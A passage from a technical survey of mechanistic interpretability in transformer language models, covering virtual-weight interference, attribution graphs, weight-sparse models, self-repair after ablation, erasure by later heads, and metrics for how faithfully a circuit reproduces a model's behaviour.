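The last factor is 1 if j is the correct token and 0 otherwise. If a weight of 2 has a source with an activation of 1 and a target with a probability of 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 nats (units based on natural logarithms) when the target is the correct token and lowers it by 0.57 nats when another token is correct. Such a weight lowers the loss on average if its target is correct more than about 28% of the time.

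The other families need more care. An ordinary gradient would assign no effect to a negative weight that keeps a feature off, so the researchers recompute whether the feature would turn on without it. Removing a QK weight shifts the head's output by a multiple of the difference between what the head copies from one position and what it copies on average. If all positions supply the same thing, the weight has no effect, as in Edin and colleagues' example of a head that switches between two positions with equal values.

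Both scores test one weight at a time, so they can miss a pair of weights that have the same effect, just as noising one input at a time misses both inputs to an OR gate.

### ACETYLCHOLINE

The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The logits for that step are a sum over three paths: the direct path from the current token and its position, the path through the attention heads, and the path through the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". All three are wrong, and "E" has the highest total only because every path gives it a fairly high score. For example, if each path gave "E" 3, its own top token 5 and the other paths' top tokens 0, "E" would total 9 and each of the other three tokens 5.

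An explanation that kept only one path, or described each path by its top token, would therefore give the wrong answer. The signs of the contributions also don't show that the model relies on each path to outweigh the others' errors, since all three paths support "E".

In the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. By the helpfulness formula, any positive weight to a token that is never correct must be harmful, since only the negative logarithm remains. But the harm is slight, because the other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". It matters mostly to a researcher interpreting the model, who would otherwise mistake it for the main thing the model has learned about "IN".

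When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead, the top ones all led to plausible endings in capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the highest.

They attribute the "utions" weight to superposition, since nothing in the training text would make it large if the model could set each virtual weight separately. This is the most likely explanation, and the case doesn't depend on how well the transcoder works, because tokens and logits are units that don't have to be learned. However, the loss was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have reduced some of these weights.

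Large weights aren't always misleading. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Filtering by effectiveness can also leave harmful weights in place. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones even at high effectiveness.

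### Two position paths that cancel

The second case concerns a feature that is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in code that lists one declaration after another. The natural way to find its trigger is to look at its largest incoming weights. In the Tokens→Features family, the largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is. The weight from the newline token is small and positive.

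This reading is wrong because position also reaches the feature through the attention heads. Turner and colleagues recorded the direct input and the input through attention at every position of 271 texts and found that they almost exactly offset each other. When the direct input rises by 1, the input through attention falls by 0.993 on average (linear fit, r² = 0.912). Their sum is close to constant, and at its largest it contributes only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

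The weights with the highest effectiveness give a better explanation. They are the negative weights from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, and the small weight from the newline token. The feature's main input arrives through attention from earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the negative weights mean that the other whitespace tokens need more of it to activate the feature. The feature becomes active on newlines because the direct path suppresses it on similar tokens.

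This example supports the complaint about units better than the "utions" weight does. The two position paths are large and opposite only because the expansion lists them separately. Treating position as one source and adding its two routes together would remove the cancellation and leave a nearly constant term. Any description would still need the negative whitespace weights, since they explain why the feature is quiet on spaces.

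### How much can be removed

If most virtual weights are interference, it should be possible to delete them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues removed weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on text that they had kept out of training:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

The full model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens, so removing 70% of the weights undoes only about 0.2% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing weights from smallest to largest did much worse at every level. Among the separate families of weights, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits.

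The most effective weights are also nearly all helpful. In a sample from the six families, the most effective helpful weight in each family had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Harmful weights are common but weak. In another random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones did about 13 times as much good in total as the harmful ones did damage.

But the remaining model is still too large to read. In that sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, which would be about 158 million of the 331 million. Many of these weights help very little, so a researcher might accept losing some. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates assume that the benefits add up, which may not hold when many weights are removed at once. Even 8 million weights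 would be nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

Turner and colleagues blame the units, and suspect that a better way of scoring the weights would make little difference. The same network can have many connections when described in one set of units and few in another. For example, a model might treat tokens as combinations of a language and a part of speech, and then need only a few rules about which combinations follow which. They also say that some of their transcoder's features mix several meanings, and that the attention heads probably do too.

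This is a reasonable hope, but they have not found such units. The same numbers also fit a model whose predictions really depend on very many small connections. Researchers also disagree about whether to look for better units among learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for learning new units. Better units would also not remove the problem discussed in the previous section. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even with a short list of helpful weights, a researcher would still have to work out how several paths interact and compete in the softmax.

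### Describing one prompt at a time

One way to avoid interference weights is to give up on a description that holds for every text. This was a main motive for attribution graphs, the method that Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic. An attribution graph describes how a model produces one token on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and the edge from node s to node t has the weight

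A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the virtual weight, including routes through the attention heads on this prompt. A feature that is silent sends nothing, so a large virtual weight between two features that never occur together never appears.

To build the graph, the researchers replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of all later MLPs. The researchers also fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors and correct for the transcoder's errors, as in the replacement models described in the first section. The graph shows these corrections as error nodes.

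Without the error corrections, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it stops there. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error nodes. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

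Even a single prompt can produce millions of edges, so the method prunes the graph:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value, and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table of weights A.
2. Add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
3. Score each node by its total influence on the outputs, counting each output in proportion to its probability. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence.
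4. Score the remaining edges in a similar way, and keep those that account for about 98%.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the graph's nodes and a five-hundredth of its edges. For one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes, and the graph's completeness score was 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. A looser setting left 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87.

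The rule uses absolute values, so it ranks edges by gross influence, and an edge of −5 counts as much as one of +5. But each edge's value is already the net contribution of every linear route between its two nodes, so the ranking can still miss cancellation among those routes.

The graphs also omit two things that matter in the cases above. They contain only active features, so a graph for a space in a block of code would not show the newline feature or the negative weight that keeps it inactive. Because they hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't show why an induction head attends to a particular token. In one example, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to an earlier "Sally", but not to the "Aunt" before it.

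Changing the units also changes which paths exist. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder per layer, they found a seven-step path through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged all of these features into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but Copenhagen and Denmark features may have been reinforcing each other in the original model, which the merged version cannot show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known, where the transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step circuits that gave the same behaviour.

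Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked their graphs against the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature affected the second. This is good evidence for short links. When they changed a feature's activation, the original model and the replacement model responded similarly one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their responses diverged quickly over further layers.

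### Training a model with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post about the project, presents this as a simple way to be sure that a model has no interference weights.

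Gao and colleagues find the circuit for a task by learning a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while meeting a target loss on that task. They replace every omitted node with its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general loss.

One of these tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

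1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening quote, and copies the output of the second.
3. The copied value raises the logit of the matching quote.

The task uses 9 of the 41 edges between this circuit's main components and the rest of the network. The researchers think someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone. They are less hopeful about their circuit for closing nested lists, whose components have well over a thousand other connections.

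The list circuit provides the best evidence that the method finds something real. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected error in the whole network is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing the task it was fitted to.

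*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of an ordinary model tested for comparison. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the leading models. In harder tasks, the sparse models' circuits still spread some concepts over nodes that also do other things.

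They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. They describe this as preliminary.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

Pruning can still give a misleading explanation of a sparse model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. Drori also found four signs that the circuits did not match what the models were doing.

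Drori's most striking result came from a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went to the store," and predicts "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the normal task. Pruning doesn't change any weights, so choosing which nodes to delete was enough to produce a behaviour that the model had never learned.

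In the normal task, one head in the original model attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because its remaining nodes are nearly inactive on everything except names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names after pruning.

The fourth sign involves prompts with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. Drori pruned only on prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, he kept the 77 that reached a low loss. On prompts where both names had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost never gave it.

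Drori says that these results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and do not tell us whether sparse training is a good idea. An important difference between his version and that of Gao and colleagues is that he replaced omitted nodes with zero, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. He expects attribution graphs to do better because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the final loss, but he did not test this.

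A comment on Drori's post connects the problem to cancellation. In a large network, an algorithm that deletes many nodes at once can remove nodes that matter but whose effects cancel. If the deleted nodes contribute +6, −5 and −1, deleting all three leaves the output unchanged, although deleting any one of them changes it. The remaining circuit can then look complete because the nodes deleted together cancel each other.

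The commenter recommends deleting random subsets of the omitted parts, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* describes a method built on this principle. It splits a network's weights into simple components and requires that the ones an input does not need can be removed in any combination, not only all together. The three parts in the example would fail this requirement, because removing just the +6 would change the output. The test can also be too strict. The commenter warns that an adversary who chooses a new subset for every input can exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit, so the comment's method makes the adversary use one choice for a whole batch of inputs.

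## Whether removing a path measures the path or the network's reaction

Suppose a path contributes X to the logit difference and an experimenter removes it. The four views imply different results. If a few paths are enough, the logit difference should fall by about X, because everything else is small or balanced and doesn't change. If opposing paths are part of the computation, it should fall by less than X whenever an opposing path was responding to the removed one. If a path has no effect of its own, the size of the fall will depend on what else the experimenter has already removed. If the problem is the choice of units, the gap between X and the fall should depend on how the experimenter divided the model into parts.

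Removing a path can lower the logit by less than the path contributed. In Oskin's removal test, for example, the logit fell by no more than half of the contribution he removed. Researchers have found similar gaps for single heads and whole layers since 2022. They disagree about the cause, and two quite different mechanisms can produce the gap.

### Two ways to measure 0.3X

Suppose an attention head adds X to the logit difference, and a later head could do the same but normally adds nothing.

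1. In the intact model, the first head contributes X and the later head contributes 0.
2. The experimenter replaces the first head's output with zero, and X disappears.
3. The later head now reads a stream without the first head's output, and contributes 0.7X.
4. The logit difference has fallen by 0.3X, and the experimenter records this as the first head's effect.

The head supplied all of X in the normal run, but the measured effect of removing it is only 0.3X because the model makes up most of the loss. X therefore overstates how necessary the head is, while 0.3X understates how much it contributed.

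Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example that produces the same numbers for another reason. An early component contributes X, and a later component reads its output and contributes −0.7X, so their net contribution is 0.3X before any intervention. Removing the early component also removes the input the later one responds to, so both contributions go to zero and the logit falls by 0.3X. In this case, 0.3X accurately measures the early component's effect in the normal run, and X is misleading because it leaves out the later component's response.

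Researchers count both cases as self-repair, because the later component's change offsets 0.7X of the loss in each. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) models the extreme versions as y = x + f, where x normally has the value u. In the erasure version, f = −x, so y is always 0. In the backup version, f is 0 when x is u and u when x is set to zero, so y is u either way. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both versions, although x supplied the whole output in the backup version and never affected it in the erasure version.

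The table compares these cases, using 0.7X instead of full compensation, and adds a third in which the later component opposes the first without reading its output. This can happen if both respond to the same earlier signal.

| | Backup | Erasure | Opposition without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later component in the normal run | 0 | −0.7X | −0.7X |
| Total in the normal run | X | 0.3X | 0.3X |
| Later component after removal of the first | 0.7X | 0 | −0.7X |
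| Total after removal of the first | 0.7X | 0 | −0.7X |
| Measured effect of the removal | 0.3X | 0.3X | X |
| Total after cutting only the link | 1.7X | X | 0.3X |

Removing the first component raises the later component's contribution by 0.7X whether the later component is a backup or an eraser, so that change doesn't distinguish them. In the untouched run, a backup contributes nothing and an eraser contributes −0.7X. An experimenter therefore has to measure the later component before intervening.

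A further experiment removes the first component's output from the later component's input but leaves it in place for everything else. If the later component stops opposing the first, it was responding to it. If it continues, the two terms simply cancel, and removing either one measures its contribution correctly.

### Backup heads in the name task

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages, other heads began copying the right name. They chose eight of these backup name movers by setting a threshold for each head's contribution after the knockout.

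In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising these heads, both in the intact model and after ablating the name movers. Head 10.2 behaved like a backup, with its effect rising from +0.05 to +0.31. Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, so more than half of its change came from no longer being harmful. The effects of two others rose by 0.10 and 0.07. Three more barely changed, so they duplicate the name movers but don't compensate for their loss.

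McDougall and colleagues examined the same knockout by comparing the contributions of later heads before and after it, then calculating each head's share of the total rise. The two negative name movers accounted for 39%. Neither copies the right name, but they raised the logit difference by suppressing that name less. So in the circuit that gave backup heads their name, about two fifths of the compensation came from weakening a suppression that is present in every normal run.

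The researchers also found that when the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress less and the backup heads copy more. McDougall and colleagues then removed the direction that stands for the right name from the input that determines where the backup heads attend. Most of these heads hardly changed, so the signal that controls them isn't simply the prediction of the name. They must also respond to some other part of the name movers' output.

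The negative heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, so head 11.10 has less to suppress. Removing head 10.7 therefore makes head 11.10 suppress more, and an experimenter would underestimate how much head 10.7 suppresses the word.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player plays professionally. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at the last token with its value from another prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternatives. They measured every later layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the change.

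In their example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the normal run, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit, the figure used in the first section's compensation example.

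The 70% therefore measures more than backup. The attention response was larger in earlier layers. The size of a layer's contribution best predicted the later response at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the response there came from MLPs that opposed the answer in the normal run, so the compensation was mainly the loss of their cancelling effect.

This supports the view that opposing paths respond to what they oppose, but it doesn't show that the opposition is useful. The experiment also treats each attention layer as one unit, although a layer contains many heads that could be doing different things. McGrath and colleagues say that whole layers are probably too coarse to capture everything relevant.

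### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda moved from facts to ordinary text and from layers to heads. They ablated each head in several models by substituting its output from unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For many heads in Pythia-1B, measured over a million tokens, removing the head changed the logit by less than the head contributed. The same was true across other model families and sizes.

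Individual measurements vary a lot around these averages. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on the next, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with large contributions showed no clear relation between contribution and effect. A uniform correction, such as multiplying every measured effect by three, would therefore make many individual measurements less accurate.

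Rushing and Nanda also found that a few MLP neurons accounted for much of the repair in the final layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens. In the smaller Pythia-160M, most of these top neurons opposed the answer in the normal run, as in the erasure case. The repairing neurons varied with the text, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

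Other neurons changed by small amounts in both directions. The researchers suspect that about 40% of the final layer's neurons shift noticeably and largely cancel one another, so the repair's gross size is much larger than its net size. The few neurons with the largest positive changes could therefore add up to more than the whole repair.

### The part that is only division

Some heads in the final layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The only later step that could respond was the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda wrote its effect as

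change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in contribution

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and the first term offsets part of the loss. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the divisor falls by 2%, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A shift of 2% in the divisor has repaired more than half of the loss.

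For one head in Pythia-160M, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens where its contribution was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value from other text, on 99% when they replaced it with an average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the logit even though the head's own contribution was positive. The researchers therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest fixing the divisor at its normal value while ablating.

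It is uncertain how much self-repair comes from normalisation. The paper gives a figure of about 30%, but describes it in one place as a share of the head's contribution and in others as a share of the self-repair. If later parts of the network repaired 70% of the contribution, for example, 30% of the contribution would be about 43% of the repair. The researchers also clipped values to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they present the number only as evidence that the effect exists and is substantial.

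The share also depends on which output is measured. A smaller divisor enlarges every output by the same ratio, so it adds less to a logit difference than to a logit, which is much larger. A divisor 2% smaller would add about 0.3 to the logit of 15, but only about 0.07 to the name task's average logit difference of 3.56. Some of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda report for the correct token's logit would probably shrink if the experiment used a logit difference instead.

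This normalisation effect arises because the removal puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. It doesn't require a part of the model that detects the loss and compensates for it. The same removal gives different results when the divisor is fixed and when it can change, which supports the view that a removal measures the component in a particular context.

### Why a model would have spare parts

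It is less obvious why backup heads exist, since no one ablates heads while the model is in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training might occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness in the same way.

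Rushing and Nanda consider another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, but the earliest one usually does it, and its output signals that the job is done. A backup head would then be an ordinary head whose job has already been done by an earlier head on this prompt.

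There is some direct evidence for this hypothesis. On general text, the researchers saw backup name movers copying names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy the name. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add three times its own output to its input. But they note that heads such as induction heads don't seem to have backups, and that the name-task circuit depends on several layers working in sequence, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

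If this is right, whether a head is a backup depends on the text. In the name task, the compensation occurs only after an intervention, but the behaviour that produces it also occurs in normal runs on other text.

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it seems, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they should still stand out even if removal considerably understates their effects. This is reasonable for a head that loses half of its measured effect, but it fails when the repair is almost complete or goes too far, as with name mover 9.6, which ranks among the most harmful heads under noising.

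### A head whose output disappears on every run

Direct logit attribution, the usual way to calculate a component's contribution, multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix to get what it adds to each logit. It needs no intervention, but it treats whatever the component writes as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output mostly does not stay there.

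They studied GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, and measured how much of a head's output remains in the stream with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is what the head wrote and a is the residual stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if the head's output is still fully present, and 0 if nothing remains in its direction. For head 0.2, the ratio was about 1 from the first layer until the end of the second, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they remove a median of 91% of its output.

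To check that this was a response to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted that head's output from what the six heads copy, but left it in the stream for everything else. The ratio after the third layer was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. The opposition is present in the untouched run and mostly disappears when this link is cut, so it is erasure as the table defines it, and backup isn't needed to explain it.

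Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this clearing of the residual stream in some neurons and compared it to memory management. It would explain why a head's output could be useful to the second layer and then disappear. Janiak and colleagues do not show what head 0.2's output is used for before it disappears.

The erasure directly affects attribution. On 30 samples of training text, the researchers took the model's top two predictions at each position and calculated how much head 0.2 and the erasing heads each contributed to the difference between those predictions. They counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on head 0.2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads removed 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to add.

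Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts designed to expose the problem. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model favours "bottom" over "top" by 1.07 logits. According to direct logit attribution, head 0.2 contributes to this preference. But when the researchers ran the head on 300 random, unrelated texts instead, its apparent contribution stayed the same. The apparent contributions of four other heads, which were also large, changed a great deal under the same test.

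The researchers conclude that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. Their test supports a slightly weaker claim, because a head that always favours "bottom" a little could pass it and still have a real effect on the output. The credit is misleading because of the measured erasure, which is 61% on average, not complete. The researchers chose the four example words because they align with what head 0.2 writes, so the examples show how wrong the attribution can be, but not how often it is wrong.

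The sum over paths is still correct here, with a positive term for the path from head 0.2 straight to the output and negative terms for the paths that go on through the erasing heads. The error comes from keeping the positive term and dropping the negative ones. An explanation that keeps only the largest few paths could easily make this error, because six heads share the erasure and each of their terms may be small. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attribution against patching and also testing prompts with different correct answers.

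### Neighbouring layers that undo each other

One head in a four-layer model may not be representative. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern between whole layers in seven families of open models. For about 100,000 tokens of text, they calculated the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. A negative value means that the next layer partly reverses what the previous layer added.

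In five of the families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had negative similarities, mostly between −0.3 and −0.15, while layers further apart did not. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The most detailed work on compensation described above uses GPT-2 small, which may have less of this kind of cancellation than later models.

A similarity of −0.2 is a modest reversal. If both layers write vectors of equal length, the later one removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, compared with 91% for head 0.2. The measure also covers the whole stream, so the reversed part may have little to do with any particular logit. But these reversals happen very often on ordinary runs. The researchers counted a correction whenever the similarity was below −0.1. Across the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of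 12.4 corrections on a newline and 7.6 on the word "sustainability".

Models learn the pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared in the middle layers by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether a layer responds to the one before it. They scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size and measured how strongly the next layer opposed it. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, the similarity became positive, most strongly in the early layers, because the next layer wrote some of the missing content itself.

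The same pair of layers can show cancellation in the normal run and backup after a removal. An experimenter who ablated the earlier layer would get a single number that combines both effects. The researchers warn that the backup may be a separate mechanism, and that the extreme settings put the model in states it doesn't reach on real text.

They also asked which parts of a layer's output the next layer reverses. They approximated the next layer by its rates of change and found directions in the stream along which its output is its input multiplied by some factor. A factor of −1 means the next layer removes everything written in that direction, and +0.5 means it adds half as much again. For layer pairs with the correction, the 50 directions that carried most of the earlier layer's output had factors clustered around −1 and +0.5. For pairs without it, the factors clustered around 0.

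This supports the view that the problem comes from the units. A layer's output contains some content that the next layer deletes and some that it strengthens, so measuring a single contribution for the whole layer mixes the two. But the 50 directions account for a little over 15% of the variation in the layer's output, and the rest may behave differently.

The researchers hypothesize that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. For the last part of the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

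### A reward model where attribution and patching disagree

A disagreement between a component's contribution and the effect of removing it does not always mean compensation or erasure. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these two measures in two reward models. Developers use such models, which score an answer with a single number, to train language models towards the answers people prefer. A component's contribution is its output multiplied by the weights that produce this score, which take the place of the unembedding matrix.

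By this measure, the late MLPs dominate. In both models, which have 32 layers, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers in each category for which Nadaf reports rankings. He then patched each of the 64 attention layers and MLPs with its value from the worse answer in a pair. The late MLPs had almost no effect. On one pair from the helpfulness category, the results for one of the models, Skywork, were:

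| Ranking | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | Last MLP, 5.60 | Second-last MLP, 1.90 | Third-last MLP, 0.91 |
| By patching effect | First MLP, 30.31 | Second MLP, 11.53 | First attention layer, 6.09 |

Across three categories, the average rank correlation between contribution size and patching effect was −0.26 in this model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf patched only one pair per category, so each average comes from three pairs.

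Nadaf attributes the result to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when a late MLP is removed. He did not test this, and it cannot explain the last MLP. Only the final normalisation and the scoring weights come after it, so no later component can make up for a change in its output. A simpler explanation is that the last MLP adds about the same amount to both answers' scores. Its contribution to either score would then be large, but exchanging one value for the other would change almost nothing. Nadaf's library can report either the contribution to one answer's score or the difference between two answers, and the paper doesn't make clear which the 5.60 is.

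The early layers have large effects for a different reason, which is that almost everything later in the network depends on them. McGrath and colleagues found the same in Chinchilla, where early layers contributed almost nothing directly but had large effects when ablated. Replacing the first MLP's output had an effect of 30.31, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between the scores of better and worse answers in this category. The replacement may therefore have disrupted the model's processing of the text as well as moving the score towards that of the worse answer.

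One could test whether the last MLP's contribution is a constant by running each answer through the unmodified model and comparing what the MLP adds to the two scores.

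## How much of the behaviour a subset of paths recovers

Removing one path tests only that path. To test a whole explanation, researchers calculate the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit recovers, usually called its faithfulness. This share depends on the circuit, but also on the formula, how the experimenter averages over prompts, and the values that replace the omitted parts.

### Three formulas

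One formula uses the loss. Let L(M) be the loss of the full model, L(C) the loss of the circuit, and L(0) the loss of an uninformative baseline. Then

loss recovered = (L(0) − L(C)) / (L(0) − L(M))

The one-layer model of Turner, Wu and Batson has a loss of 3.38, and uniform guessing has a loss of 8.32. A circuit with a loss of 4.37 would recover 80% of the difference. The share would be lower against a better baseline, such as guessing tokens by their overall frequency. If that baseline had a loss of 6, the same circuit would recover 62%.

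Researchers use loss recovered with causal scrubbing, a strict test that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe it in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the experimenter writes the network as a tree in which every path from input to output is separate, and states what each node in the circuit represents. The experimenter then replaces each activation with one from a random prompt for which the hypothesis predicts the same output. If the hypothesis is that a node detects even numbers, its value can come from a prompt with any other even number. Values outside the circuit can come from any prompt. The test checks the explanation as well as the choice of parts. However, the tree grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers often cannot run the test.

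Another formula uses the logit difference, m. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the recovered share as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues used the simpler ratio m(C) / m(M) for the name task. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, and the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, so that the empty circuit has a logit difference of −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then recovers 50% by the first formula and 0% by the second.

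The third measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's probabilities, p, and the circuit's, q:

KL = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative.

Each measure leaves something out:

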